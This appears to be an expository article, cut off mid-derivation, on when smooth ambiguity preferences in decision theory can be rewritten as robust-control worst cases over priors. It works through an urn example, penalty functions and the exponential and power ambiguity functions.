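# Smooth ambiguity preferences and robust control: when averaging over models equals a worst case over priors

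## What are smooth ambiguity and robust control, and what would it mean for one to reduce to the other?

Expected utility, the standard rule in decision theory, weighs the value of each outcome by its probability and selects the action with the highest total. The rule needs probabilities, but often there are several candidate sets of them and no sure way to pick one. Smooth ambiguity preferences and robust control are two ways to handle this. A decision maker with smooth ambiguity preferences averages an action's expected utility over the candidates, using a function that gives shortfalls more weight than gains. A decision maker who uses robust control assumes that, within limits, the truth will be unfavorable to whatever she does, and picks the action that does best under that assumption.

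Several authors have shown how to rewrite the averaging formula as a worst-case formula, in which the decision maker's probabilities over the candidate models shift towards those that are worse for them. How far this establishes that one approach reduces to the other depends on what "reduces" means.

### An urn with two possible contents

Suppose an urn holds eight balls. Either four of them are black or only one is, and the decision maker does not know which. A bet pays €64 if she draws a black ball and nothing otherwise.

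She is unsure about two things. Even if she knew the contents, she would not know which ball will come up. That is risk, and the odds are plain. She also does not know the contents, and that is ambiguity. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, define risk as unknown outcomes with known probabilities and ambiguity as unknown weights on alternative probability models. (They add misspecification, which would arise here if the urn in fact held six black balls and both candidates were wrong.)

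Each possible content is a *model*, a probability distribution over outcomes that may be the true one. The letter θ indexes the models. The chance of black is 1/2 under θ₁ and 1/8 under θ₂. A *prior*, μ, is a probability distribution over the models, and here the decision maker gives each model probability 1/2. Averaging the models, weighted by the prior, gives the *predictive distribution* over outcomes, under which black has probability ½ × ½ + ½ × ⅛ = 5/16.

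The same kind of uncertainty arises outside urn problems. *Model Uncertainty* (Marinacci, 2015) describes a 70-year-old smoker who consults the heart-risk calculators of five medical bodies. Their estimates of his chance of a heart attack in the next ten years range from 25% to 53%. Each distinct estimate is a model for him, and his prior reflects how much he trusts each source.

### Expected utility and Ellsberg's objection

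The rules compare actions by utilities instead of euros. Let the utility of c euros be u(c) = √c, which makes the decision maker moderately risk averse. The prize then has utility 8 and losing has utility 0, so the bet has expected utility 4 under θ₁ and 1 under θ₂. An action's *utility profile*, X(θ), lists its expected utility under each model, so the bet has X = (4, 1). Every rule below assigns a single number to the profile.

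Expected utility is the plain average:

∫ X dμ = ½ × 4 + ½ × 1 = 2.5

The predictive distribution gives the same number directly, since 5/16 × 8 = 2.5. Leonard Savage gave the rule its modern foundation in 1954, with axioms under which a person's choices reveal one subjective probability distribution and one utility function. In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, Formenti (2026) surveys the rules that came after Savage and stresses that his rule is strong advice, since anyone who accepts the axioms ought to act as if she held a unique belief.

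But averaging loses information about how much the models disagree. An urn of sixteen balls that everyone knows to contain five black ones also gets exactly 2.5. Marinacci gives a more extreme example, comparing two models that each make a different outcome certain with many almost identical models, all close to even odds. A uniform prior over either collection gives practically the same even-odds prediction.

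Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, thought that many reasonable people care about this difference. Offered a bet on an urn with a known even mix of two colours or on an urn with an unknown mix, people tend to prefer the known urn whichever colour wins. No single probability for the unknown urn can justify this, because both colours would need probabilities below one half, and the two must sum to one. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, describes such people as acting "as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates" would indicate. He also holds that their behaviour does not maximise expected utility under any probabilities.

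The two remarks are compatible only if the pessimistic weights change with the bet. The same person puts more weight on urns with few black balls when she bets on black, and on urns with few white balls when she bets on white. These weights form the adjusted prior on which the comparison between smooth ambiguity and robust control depends.

Whether such choices are a mistake is still in dispute. Formenti thinks they are defensible for a fully rational person, at least when the stakes are high. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002) call the normative case debatable and claim only that many people would stand by these choices after thinking them over. Their paper, *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, is the working version of the article that introduced smooth ambiguity preferences. Moscati (2024), in *Ellsberg 1961*, reviews the large experimental and theoretical literature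 that grew out of Ellsberg's article. Two branches of the theory matter here, and they differ in whether they keep a single prior.

### Guarding against the worst case

The more drastic branch has a root older than Ellsberg. In 1950 the statistician Abraham Wald proposed judging each action by its expected utility under the least favourable model, with no prior at all. For the bet that gives 1. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published a more flexible version in 1989, *maxmin expected utility*. The decision maker has a set K of probabilities that she takes seriously, and she values an action by its lowest expected utility over the set. With priors over models in the role of those probabilities, the formula is

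min over Q in K of ∫ X dQ

If K contains every prior that gives each model at least 1/4, the worst one for the bet is (1/4, 3/4), and the bet is worth 1.75. If K contains only μ, the rule is expected utility again.

Membership of K is all or nothing. A prior just inside the border counts fully and one just outside does not count at all. Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini softened this in 2006 with *variational preferences*, under which every prior enters the minimisation at a cost c(Q):

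min over Q of { ∫ X dQ + c(Q) }

The decision maker hardly worries about a prior with a high penalty. Maxmin expected utility is the special case in which the penalty is zero for priors in K and infinite for all others.

*Multiplier preferences* are the special case that has done most of the work in applications. Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought them into economics in 2001, and Tomasz Strzalecki supplied axioms for them in 2011. The cost is c(Q) = κ KL(Q‖μ), where κ is a positive number and KL(Q‖μ) is the *relative entropy* of Q with respect to μ:

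KL(Q‖μ) = ∫ log(dQ/dμ) dQ

Relative entropy measures how far Q is from μ. It is zero when the two coincide and infinite if Q gives weight to a model that μ rules out. In the urn example, where μ = (1/2, 1/2), it is ⅓ log(⅔) + ⅔ log(4/3) ≈ 0.057 for Q = (1/3, 2/3) and log 2 ≈ 0.693 for Q = (0, 1), which puts all the weight on θ₂. With κ = 1, the minimum for the bet is at roughly Q = (0.05, 0.95), where expected utility is 1.14 and the penalty is 0.50, so the bet is worth 1.64. A larger κ keeps Q closer to μ, so the value approaches 2.5 as κ grows and 1 as κ falls toward zero.

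Hansen and Sargent note that the axioms for variational preferences do not single out relative entropy. It is one of a family of measures of the distance between probability distributions, and its main attraction is that the minimisation has a neat solution.

The term "robust control" comes from engineering, where control theorists know a system's equations only approximately and design rules for steering it that still perform tolerably when the equations are inaccurate. Hansen and Sargent write the economic counterpart as a two-player zero-sum game. The decision maker picks an action to maximize her objective, and an imaginary opponent picks the prior to minimize it, subject to a penalty for departing from the baseline μ. The opponent is a device for finding robust decisions. Hansen and Sargent think the worst-case prior is worth inspecting, but they do not present it as what the decision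 maker confidently believes. Maxmin, variational and multiplier preferences all fit this game, and they differ in how tightly they restrict the opponent.

### Averaging with a concave function

The gentler branch keeps the single prior μ and has no opponent. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed ranking actions by

∫ φ(X) dμ

where φ is an increasing function, the *ambiguity function*. To express the result in units of utility, one applies the inverse of φ at the end:

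C(X) = φ⁻¹( ∫ φ(X) dμ )

If φ is the square root, the bet's profile (4, 1) becomes (2, 1), which averages 1.5, and squaring that gives a value of 2.25. A linear φ would give the neutral value of 2.5, so ambiguity lowers the bet's value by 0.25 units of utility. Any strictly concave φ (one whose graph bends downwards) gives a value below the plain average whenever the action's expected utility differs across models.

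The rule applies another function to expected utilities, which are abstract quantities, so it is easier to understand in money. Under θ₁ the bet has expected utility 4, which is also the utility of a sure €16. Under θ₂ it has expected utility 1, the utility of a sure €1. These sure amounts are the bet's certainty equivalents within each model. The decision maker then faces a gamble on the contents of the urn that yields €16 or €1. She may dislike that gamble more than an ordinary lottery with the same prizes and odds, so she evaluates it with a second utility function, v. Let v(c) be the fourth root of c. Then v(16) = 2 and v(1) = 1, the average is 1.5, and the sure amount with that v-value is 1.5⁴, or about €5.06.

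In one formula this is the *nested certainty equivalent*:

v⁻¹( ∫ v( u⁻¹( E_θ[u] ) ) dμ )

Here E_θ[u], or X(θ), is the action's expected utility under model θ. *Optimal Investment in Ambiguous Financial Markets with Learning* (Bäuerle and Mahayni, 2023) calls the whole expression the double certainty equivalent. The investor in that paper tries to maximize it without knowing the average growth rate of share prices.

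The nested formula applies u⁻¹ and then v to X(θ) before averaging, so matching it with ∫ φ(X) dμ gives φ = v∘u⁻¹. For the bet, u⁻¹ squares its argument and v takes the fourth root, so φ is the square root. The two formulas give the same answer, since the utility of €5.06 is 2.25. If v and u were the same function, φ would be a straight line and the bet would be worth €6.25, whose utility is 2.5. Ambiguity therefore lowers the bet's value to this decision maker by about €1.19.

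So φ is concave exactly when v is more concave than u. In this theory, a decision maker is ambiguity averse if they are more averse to uncertainty about which model is right than to risk within a model. Someone whose u and v are the same sharply curved function may refuse almost every gamble and still be ambiguity neutral.

Klibanoff and colleagues derive the formula from three assumptions about choice. The decision maker follows expected utility when she chooses among lotteries with known odds, which reveals u. She also follows expected utility when she bets on which model is right, which reveals μ and v. Finally, she is indifferent between any action and a bet that pays the action's certainty equivalent under whichever model is right.

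The bets on models are the doubtful part, since it is not obvious how anyone could settle them. Klibanoff and colleagues reply that an observable event can often stand in for a model, such as the discovery that a particular expert was the best informed. Marinacci grants that models are generally unobservable, so learning someone's prior may mean asking about hypothetical bets.

The smooth rule was designed to separate a person's information from her attitude to ambiguity, which maxmin expected utility does not do. If one person's set K is larger than another's, she may know less or she may be more cautious, and we cannot tell which from the formula. In the smooth rule, μ represents the information and φ the attitude, so an economist can change one while holding the other fixed. For example, to study how a contract changes when the worker is more ambiguity averse than the employer but both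 have the same information, an economist can give them the same μ and different φ.

Maxmin is a limiting case of smooth ambiguity preferences. Marinacci derives the limit for φ(x) = −exp(−λx), where λ measures ambiguity aversion. For the bet, C(X) is 2.39 at λ = 0.1, 1.64 at λ = 1 and 1.07 at λ = 10. As λ grows without bound, C(X) falls to 1, which is Wald's worst case over the models to which μ gives positive probability.

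### The claim that they are the same

Multiplier preferences with κ = 1 gave 1.64 through a search for the worst prior, and the exponential ambiguity function with λ = 1 gave the same value through an average.

Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*, explain the match. They consider a decision maker who accepts her models but doubts her prior, and they let the prior vary at a cost proportional to relative entropy. The minimised value is

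−κ log ∫ exp(−X/κ) dμ

This equals C(X) for the exponential φ with λ = 1/κ. Hansen and Miao therefore interpret the smooth formula as a robust adjustment of the prior that puts extra weight on the models in which the decision maker does badly.

Bäuerle and Mahayni use power functions for both u and v, rewrite the investor's objective as an optimisation over alternative weights on the possible growth rates, and conclude that smooth ambiguity is "nothing else than a special kind of robust control". They credit earlier work with laying the groundwork for this link, in particular a 2014 paper by Iwaki and Osaki that connects φ to distorted probabilities.

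Hansen and Miao describe a particular robust-control problem as a special case of smooth ambiguity, while Bäuerle and Mahayni describe smooth ambiguity itself as a special case of robust control. Both can be true, because "robust control" is a broad term and the relative-entropy penalty is only one way to restrain the opponent. The broader claim needs support beyond the exponential case, and Bäuerle and Mahayni prove their results for power functions in one kind of investment problem. When the investor is less averse to ambiguity than to risk, so that φ is convex, their formula uses the best weights instead of the worst ones, and it would be odd to call that robustness.

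Formenti notes that in 2011 Simone Cerreia-Vioglio and three co-authors gave a general axiomatic representation that covers both variational and smooth ambiguity preferences. This shared representation does not make one rule a special case of the other. If the smooth rule is a worst-case rule in a strong sense, then a method for solving ordinary Bayesian problems may also solve ambiguity problems, once someone has found the right prior. The separation between information and attitude that Klibanoff and colleagues valued would also look different, since a penalty on priors has to combine the information in μ with the attitude in φ.

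### Four meanings of "reduces"

The claim can mean at least four things, and the sections that follow take them in the order given here.

The weakest form of reduction requires a function R(Q, s), called the *penalty function*, such that for every utility profile X the smooth value C(X) equals the minimum of R(Q, s) over all alternative priors Q, where s = ∫ X dQ is the expected utility under Q. For multiplier preferences, R(Q, s) = s + κ KL(Q‖μ), which is the sum of expected utility and a term that depends only on Q. For other ambiguity functions there is no reason to expect such a sum, so "penalised worst case" here covers more than variational preferences.

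Under a much stricter reading, the reduction must be to maxmin expected utility itself, with one set of priors K, fixed in advance, whose lowest expected utility equals C(X) for every action X. It is easy to find a set that works for a single action. For example, among the priors that give θ₁ a probability of at least 5/12, the lowest expected utility of the urn bet is 1 + 3 × 5/12 = 2.25, the same value the square root gives. But that set would also have to give the right value for every other bet the decision maker might face.

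One can also ignore values and compare only actions. The decision maker might choose the same action as an ordinary Bayesian with a different prior, who maximises expected utility. Marinacci proves a result of this kind when φ and the payoffs are strictly concave. To get the adjusted prior, multiply each μ(θ) by the slope φ′(X(θ)), where X is the profile of the best action, and rescale the products to sum to one. The square root has slopes 1/4 and 1/2 at 4 and 1, so if the urn bet were the best action available, the adjusted prior would be (1/3, 2/3).

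Under that prior the bet has expected utility 2, while its smooth value is 2.25, so the two criteria agree on the action but not on its value. The formula also uses the best action to construct the prior, so finding the action by first writing down the prior would take a further argument.

The remaining meaning concerns time. Marinacci's survey deals only with choices made once, whereas an investor who watches share prices for ten years revises her opinion of the models as she goes. For the equivalence to hold over time, the smooth decision maker and the robust one would have to agree at every date, after every piece of news. Equal values at the start do not guarantee this, or even that either decision maker is *time consistent*, meaning that the plan she thinks best today is still the one she would choose if she applied the same rule again next year.

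## Why can an average over models be rewritten as a worst case over priors?

A concave curve lies on or below each of its tangent lines. This is enough to rewrite the smooth value C(X) as a worst case over priors for any concave ambiguity function φ. The tangent at a profile X yields a prior, and with a suitable penalty on priors, that prior is the worst case for X. The urn bet, with X = (4, 1), an even prior μ and the square root for φ, serves to check each step. E_Q X means ∫ X dQ.

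### A tangent line gives the adjusted prior

Let Y be the profile of some other action. Under each model, concavity gives

φ(Y) ≤ φ(X) + φ′(X)(Y − X)

and averaging both sides with μ gives

∫ φ(Y) dμ ≤ ∫ φ(X) dμ + ∫ φ′(X)(Y − X) dμ

Suppose the decision maker likes Y at least as much as X. Then the left side is at least as large as the first term on the right, so the last integral cannot be negative. That integral is a weighted sum of the differences Y − X, with weights φ′(X)μ. The weights are positive but need not sum to one, so we divide them by their total:

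Q*(θ) = φ′(X(θ)) μ(θ) / ∫ φ′(X) dμ

Q* is the adjusted prior, as in Marinacci's result, except that X need not be the best action available. If C(Y) ≥ C(X), then E_Q* Y ≥ E_Q* X.

For the bet, Q* is again (1/3, 2/3) and E_Q* X = 2, so every profile that she likes at least as much as the bet must have an expected utility of at least 2 under (1/3, 2/3). For example, the profile (1, 4) and a sure 2.25 are both worth 2.25 to her, as the bet is, and their expected utilities are 3 and 2.25. The converse is false, because (6, 0) also has an expected utility of 2 but is worth only 1.5 to her.

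On a graph with utility under θ₁ on one axis and utility under θ₂ on the other, the profiles at least as good as the bet fill a region with a curved lower edge. The line ⅓y₁ + ⅔y₂ = 2 touches that edge at (4, 1), and the whole region lies on one side of it. This is called a supporting line, and the adjusted prior determines its slope.

Because φ is concave, φ′ is larger where X is lower, so Q* moves weight towards the models under which the action does badly. The size of this shift depends on the action. For (1, 4) the adjusted prior is (2/3, 1/3). For (14, 11), which is the urn bet plus a sure 10 units of utility, it is about (0.47, 0.53), since the square root is nearly linear over that range. A linear φ has the same slope everywhere and leaves the prior at μ.

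### Priors as prices

A worst case also needs a penalty, or the minimum would put all the weight on the worst model. Define R(Q, s) as the highest C(Y) among profiles Y with E_Q Y ≤ s.

This has the same form as a consumer's budget problem. The prior Q lists the price of a unit of utility under each model, s is the budget, and R is the value of the best profile the decision maker can afford. Consumer theory calls R indirect utility. Martínez-Legaz and Quah (2006), in *A contribution to duality theory, applied to the measurement of risk aversion*, write it as the highest utility among bundles that cost at most a given income.

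The smooth value is then

C(X) = min over Q of R(Q, E_Q X)

and the proof is short. With a budget of E_Q X she can always afford X itself, so R(Q, E_Q X) is at least C(X) for every Q. Under Q* she can afford nothing better. Any Y with E_Q* Y ≤ E_Q* X makes the last integral in the averaged inequality zero or negative, so ∫ φ(Y) dμ ≤ ∫ φ(X) dμ. Hence R(Q*, E_Q* X) = C(X), and the minimum is at the adjusted prior.

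Here is the search for the urn bet.

| Prior Q | Budget E_Q X | Best affordable profile | R(Q, E_Q X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.50) | 2.50 | (2.50, 2.50) | 2.50 |
| (0.40, 0.60) | 2.20 | (3.30, 1.47) | 2.29 |
| (1/3, 2/3) | 2.00 | (4.00, 1.00) | 2.25 |
| (0.25, 0.75) | 1.75 | (5.25, 0.58) | 2.33 |
| (0.10, 0.90) | 1.30 | (11.70, 0.14) | 3.61 |

At equal weights, she could trade utility under θ₁ for utility under θ₂ one for one, and she would exchange the bet for a sure 2.5. At weights (0.25, 0.75), she could get three units of utility under θ₁ for each unit she gave up under θ₂, and she would trade for more utility under θ₁. She would keep the bet as it is only at weights (1/3, 2/3), where the rate is two for one.

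For every concave φ, R(Q, s) is at least s, and it equals s when Q = μ. The first property holds because a sure s has average s under any prior, and the second because no profile with average s under μ, the original prior, is worth more than a sure s. The excess R(Q, s) − s is therefore a penalty that is never negative and is zero at μ. It follows that the smooth value lies between two expected utilities, E_Q* X ≤ C(X) ≤ E_μ X. For the bet, the three numbers are 2, 2.25 and 2.5.

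If φ is differentiable, μ is the only prior without a penalty, so an economist who knew only R could find the decision maker's original prior. Her attitude to ambiguity shows in how fast R rises away from μ. Greater ambiguity aversion means lower penalties. Someone with the same μ and a more concave φ values every profile at most as highly as she does, so the best available profile is also worth no more to him, and his R is at most as large everywhere.

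### A formula for the penalty

R is defined by a search over whole profiles, which is awkward when there are many models. A Lagrange multiplier k ≥ 0, which penalizes exceeding the budget, reduces this to a search over one number.

Let Z = dQ/dμ, the ratio of the new weight on each model to the old one, so that E_Q Y = ∫ ZY dμ. For any affordable Y,

∫ φ(Y) dμ ≤ ∫ φ(Y) dμ + k(s − ∫ ZY dμ) = ks + ∫ [φ(Y) − kZY] dμ

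The square bracket involves one model at a time, so we can pick the best Y(θ) for each model separately. The highest value of φ(x) − zx over all x is −φ*(z), where

φ*(z) = inf over x of [xz − φ(x)]

is the *concave conjugate* of φ. Each k thus gives an upper bound of ks − ∫ φ*(kZ) dμ on what she can reach. The lowest of these bounds is exact, provided s lies strictly inside the range of utilities on which φ is defined, because the problem maximises a concave function under a linear constraint. Applying φ⁻¹ to return to units of utility gives

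R(Q, s) = φ⁻¹( inf over k ≥ 0 of [ks − ∫ φ*(kZ) dμ] )

The best profile satisfies φ′(Y) = kZ. This condition reverses the rule for the adjusted prior by starting from a prior and finding the profile for which that prior is the worst case.

For the square root, φ*(z) = −1/(4z). At Q* = (1/3, 2/3) the ratios are Z = (2/3, 4/3), and with s = 2 the expression in square brackets is 2k + 9/(32k). Its minimum is 1.5, at k = 3/8, and 1.5² = 2.25. The multiplier k = 3/8 equals ∫ φ′(X) dμ = ½ × ¼ + ½ × ½, the total we divided by to get Q*. The minimization over k has a closed-form solution for the ambiguity functions in common use, and the exponential one gives relative entropy again.

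### The general theorem

The tangent argument relies on C being an average of φ, but the conclusion holds far more widely. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2011) proved a representation of this kind in *Uncertainty averse preferences* for all complete, transitive, convex and monotone preferences.

Cerreia-Vioglio (2011), in *Objective Rationality and Uncertainty Averse Preferences*, restates the theorem with its axioms in full. The decision maker ranks acts, which assign a consequence to each state of the world. She can compare any two acts, and her comparisons are transitive. She prefers an act whose consequence is better in every state. If she is indifferent between two acts, she likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. This axiom is called *uncertainty aversion*, and it is why the preferences are called convex. Her rankings are continuous in the mixing weights, and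 she obeys expected utility when ranking consequences that do not depend on the state. Finally, there are arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad consequences.

These conditions hold if and only if she ranks acts by

min over p of G( ∫ u(f) dp, p )

where f is the act, u is a utility function, p ranges over all probabilities on the states, and G is increasing in expected utility. G plays the part of R. Given u, it is unique. It also satisfies min over p of G(t, p) = t, the counterpart of the fact that a sure s has value s and carries no penalty at μ.

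G is also *quasiconvex*, meaning that its value at a mixture never exceeds the higher of its values at the two ingredients. In the shopping problem, suppose we mix two price lists and their budgets in the same proportions. Any profile affordable after the mixing was affordable in at least one of the original situations, so mixing cannot raise the best attainable value above both original values. The minimisation over priors is therefore well behaved. In the table, R falls to 2.25 and then only rises.

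Drapeau and Kupper (2012) proved a related theorem in finance, in *Risk Preferences and their Robust Representation*. They measure risk, so the signs are reversed and they look for the largest risk where the smooth rule has a smallest value. Their version for random variables covers bounded payoffs. It assumes that diversification does not raise risk, that a payoff certain to be higher is not riskier, and that risk satisfies a continuity condition called the Fatou property. Under this condition, if a bounded sequence of payoffs converges and none of them is riskier than Y, then the limit is not riskier than Y. This lets them restrict the search to ordinary, countably additive probabilities. With finitely many models, as in the urn, the restriction makes no difference.

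Their proof shows why no average is necessary. Translated to utility profiles, it starts from the set of all profiles worth at least m. That set is convex, and a closed convex set is fully described by the half-spaces that contain it. So X is worth at least m exactly when, for every prior Q, its expected utility under Q is at least the lowest that any profile worth m has under Q. The value C(X) is the highest m at which X passes this test for every Q. In the urn example with the square root, the binding test is the one under the adjusted prior Q* = (1/3, 2/3), where the lowest expected utility compatible with value m is 8m/9. The urn bet has expected utility 2 under Q*, so it passes up to m = 2.25. Under μ, it would pass up to 2.5.

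Drapeau and Kupper compute the penalty for certainty equivalents in the same order. They use a Lagrange multiplier to find the smallest expected payoff that can reach a given value, then invert the result to get R.

Källblad (2018), in *Risk- and ambiguity-averse portfolio optimization with quasiconcave utility functionals*, notes that the axioms of Klibanoff and colleagues are stronger than those of the general theorem, so for bounded payoffs smooth ambiguity preferences are a special case of this class. To get a minimum over priors, one treats the models as the states. Borgonovo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Nonconcave Portfolio Choice under Smooth Ambiguity*, do this for an investor who does not know a share's expected return, with each possible expected return as one model. They assume that φ is concave, non-decreasing and upper semicontinuous, a weak form of continuity.

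The theorem also applies to the outcomes themselves, where the worst case is a predictive distribution. In the urn, the prior (1/3, 2/3) gives a black ball probability ⅓ × ½ + ⅔ × ⅛ = ¼, compared with 5/16 under μ. With two models, each prediction comes from just one prior. If the decision maker also considered it possible that the urn held two black balls, that third model alone would give ¼ too, as would many mixtures of the three. The penalty on a prediction is then the lowest penalty among the priors that produce it.

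The assumptions exclude some cases, including the square root. Consequences can be arbitrarily bad, so u takes every real value, but the square root is undefined for negative numbers. Drapeau and Kupper handle this by assigning an infinite loss outside the permitted range. The tangent argument also covers the square root directly as long as its slopes are finite, but its slope at zero is infinite. This matters for a bet with profile (4, 0), which has value 1. For the prior (q, 1 − q) with q > 0, R is 1/(1 − q), which approaches 1 as q shrinks. At q = 0, the prior places no limit on utility under θ₁, so R is infinite. The worst-case value of 1 is therefore a limit that no prior attains.

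The theorem applies so broadly that we learn less from it about smooth ambiguity in particular. Maxmin expected utility and multiplier preferences satisfy the same axioms. So does ordinary expected utility, for which G(t, p) is t at the decision maker's own probability and infinite at all others. Conversely, a minimum of this form always produces convex preferences. Calling a rule a penalised worst case therefore means only that, continuity aside, the decision maker prefers more to less and never ranks a mixture of two options below both of them. Any closer connection between smooth ambiguity and robust control must lie in the shape of R.

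### Quasiconcave values and concave values

Preferences are convex exactly when C is *quasiconcave*, meaning that a mixture of two profiles is worth at least as much as the worse of the two. De Giorgi and Mahmoud (2016), in *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice*, explain this equivalence and connect it to the wish to diversify. The smooth rule has this property because ∫ φ(X) dμ is concave in X and applying φ⁻¹ preserves the order of its values.

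For example, (4, 1) and (1, 4) are both worth 2.25, and the half-and-half mixture (2.5, 2.5) is worth 2.5. The mixture must be taken model by model, though. Each of the two profiles gives her an even chance of 4 or 1, so an even lottery over the two gives the same even chance. If she evaluates that lottery only by its overall distribution of expected utilities, it is again worth 2.25, and she has gained nothing. Drapeau and Kupper draw this distinction in general. When mixing means randomising between distributions, a certainty equivalent is quasiconcave for any increasing function. When it means mixing payoffs state by state, the function has to be concave too. (In their notation it is a convex loss function.)

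*Concavity* is stronger than quasiconcavity and requires a mixture of two profiles to be worth at least the average of their values. The minimum formula does not need concavity, because the proof only uses the sets of profiles worth at least m, and quasiconcavity already makes those sets convex.

Some ambiguity functions give a C that is quasiconcave but not concave. Let φ(x) = 2x up to x = 2 and x + 2 above it, so that an extra unit of utility counts half as much once she has 2. With the even prior, (0, 4) is worth 1.5 and (2, 8) is worth 5. Their midpoint, (1, 6), is worth 3, which is more than the lower of the two values, as quasiconcavity allows, but less than their average of 3.25, so C is not concave. Slightly rounding off the corner of φ at 2 would change these numbers very little.

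The condition that separates the cases concerns the *ambiguity tolerance* T(x) = −φ′(x)/φ″(x), which is large where φ is nearly straight. C is concave when T is concave. Hennessy and Lapan (2006), in *On the Nature of Certainty Equivalent Functionals*, make the corresponding connection for ordinary risk, between a concave certainty equivalent and a risk tolerance that is concave in wealth. An approximation explains why. If the models disagree only a little, then

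C(X) ≈ mean − variance / (2T(mean))

where μ determines the mean and variance of X. For the urn bet the mean is 2.5, the variance is 2.25 and T(x) = 2x, which gives 2.275, close to the true 2.25. If T grows at an increasing rate, then the deduction for disagreement can shrink so fast as utility rises that the value of the action rises faster and faster, and C bends the wrong way.

The square root passes because its tolerance, 2x, is linear. The other power functions and the logarithm also pass because their tolerance is proportional to x, and the exponential passes because its tolerance is constant. For the square root, concavity also follows from the fact that doubling every expected utility doubles C. *Uniqueness of Recursive Utility with Unbounded Consumption and Non-Expected Utility* (2026) states the known result that a quasiconcave function with this scaling property is concave on positive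 profiles.

This is consistent with the statement in *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Stopping Problems in Discrete Time* (2017) that a certainty equivalent is concave only for linear and exponential functions, because that result allows payoffs anywhere on the real line. A concave tolerance that stays positive over the whole line must be constant, and a constant tolerance means an exponential φ. This restriction doesn't apply to the square root here, because the utilities are all positive.

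Drapeau and Kupper prove, under their sign convention, that C is concave exactly when the penalty function R(Q, s) is concave in s for every Q. Martínez-Legaz and Quah give the same equivalence for a consumer's income. For the square root, R is proportional to s, so it is concave in s. For the function with the corner, at Q = (0.4, 0.6), R rises by about 0.83 per unit of s below s = 2 and by 1.25 above it, so it is not concave in s.

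For a single choice between actions, the difference hardly matters. Smooth preferences always have a concave representation, ∫ φ(X) dμ, and only converting it back to units of utility can make it non-concave. But De Giorgi and Mahmoud point out that some other convex preferences have no concave representation. The difference matters more when the value is used in further calculations. In Källblad's investment problem, which allows any quasiconcave criterion of this form, the best attainable value need not be concave or continuous in the investor's starting wealth.

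### When φ is convex

A convex curve lies on or above its tangents, so every inequality in the argument reverses. The penalty function becomes the *lowest* C(Y) among profiles with E_Q Y ≥ s, and C(X) becomes the *maximum* over Q of R(Q, E_Q X).

Let φ(x) = x². The urn bet is then worth √8.5 ≈ 2.92, more than its average of 2.5. The slopes of φ are 8 and 2, so Q* = (0.8, 0.2), which puts more weight on the model with more black balls. R is 2.5 at μ, 2.92 at Q* and 2.83 at (1, 0). The decision maker behaves as if she could pick the prior that suits her bet, with a penalty for moving away from μ.

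When φ(x) = x², no penalty can turn the average into a worst case. Under any prior, the expected utility of a mixture lies between those of its two components, so if R is non-decreasing in s, a minimum of R over priors cannot value the mixture below the worse component. But (4, 1) and (1, 4) are each worth 2.92 under this φ, while their midpoint is worth 2.5. Wakker and Yang (2019) establish the underlying equivalence for a broad class of weighted-utility rules, in which preferences are convex only if utility is concave. Here φ plays the role of utility.

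People sometimes make ambiguity-loving choices. *Beyond Uncertainty Aversion* (2019) recalls Ellsberg's 2001 observation that many people would rather bet on a colour from an urn holding ten colours in unknown proportions than from one holding them in equal proportions. The same people may well avoid the unknown urn when there are only two colours. An S-shaped φ, convex at low utilities and concave at higher ones, could produce both choices. For such a person, neither the minimum nor the maximum gives the right value for every action, although the minimum still works among actions whose expected utilities all stay in the range where φ is concave.

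## What penalty does each common ambiguity function imply?

For the ambiguity functions that economists use most, the best profile available under a given prior has a simple form, and so does the penalty function R(Q, s). An exponential φ gives a penalty that is added to expected utility, while a power or logarithmic φ gives a factor that multiplies it. This difference determines whether smooth ambiguity preferences are also variational preferences.

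### The exponential function

Let φ(x) = −e^(−ax), where a > 0 measures ambiguity aversion. The best affordable profile satisfies φ′(Y) = kZ, with Z = dQ/dμ as before. Here φ′(Y) = ae^(−aY), so taking logarithms gives

Y = t − (1/a) log Z

where t is the same for every model. The budget determines t. Since the expectation of log Z under Q is KL(Q‖μ), the condition E_Q Y = s requires t = s + KL(Q‖μ)/a. The value of the profile is t itself, because ∫ e^(−aY) dμ = e^(−at) ∫ Z dμ = e^(−at). Therefore R(Q, s) = s + KL(Q‖μ)/a, and

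C(X) = min over Q of { E_Q X + KL(Q‖μ)/a }

Probabilists call this identity the Donsker–Varadhan formula. It is the identity behind Hansen and Miao's match between the exponential rule and multiplier preferences, with κ = 1/a. Hashidate (2026), in *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility*, gives a shorter proof that skips the budget problem. Define the adjusted prior by

Q*(θ) = μ(θ) e^(−aX(θ)) / ∫ e^(−aX) dμ

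The denominator equals e^(−aC(X)), so log(dQ*/dμ) = a(C(X) − X). Substituting this into KL(Q‖Q*) and rearranging gives

E_Q X + KL(Q‖μ)/a = C(X) + KL(Q‖Q*)/a

The last term is never negative and is zero only when Q = Q*, so Q* is the only minimizer. The equation also gives the exact amount by which the objective at any other prior exceeds the minimum.

For the urn bet with a = 1, the weights e^(−4) and e^(−1) give Q* = (0.047, 0.953), the same worst prior as multiplier preferences with κ = 1, and the value is 1.645. The even prior would give 2.5, which exceeds this value by KL(μ‖Q*) = 0.855. Putting all the weight on θ₂ would give 1 + log 2 = 1.693, which exceeds it by only 0.049.

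The prior μ enters this penalty only through the relative entropy, and the attitude toward ambiguity enters only through 1/a. The penalty therefore preserves the separation between information and attitude that Klibanoff and colleagues wanted. The two are harder to separate for other ambiguity functions.

### Power functions

Let φ(x) = x^p/p, where p is below 1 and not zero, and utilities are positive. The square root is the case p = ½. The value is C(X) = (∫ X^p dμ)^(1/p), an average called a power mean.

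Bäuerle and Mahayni rewrite this mean using a version of Hölder's inequality with the sign reversed. Let W(θ) be any positive weights and let r = p/(p − 1). Suppose first that p lies between 0 and 1, so that r is negative. Write X^p as (XW)^p × W^(−p) and apply the ordinary Hölder inequality with exponents 1/p and 1/(1 − p):

∫ X^p dμ ≤ (∫ XW dμ)^p × (∫ W^r dμ)^(1−p)

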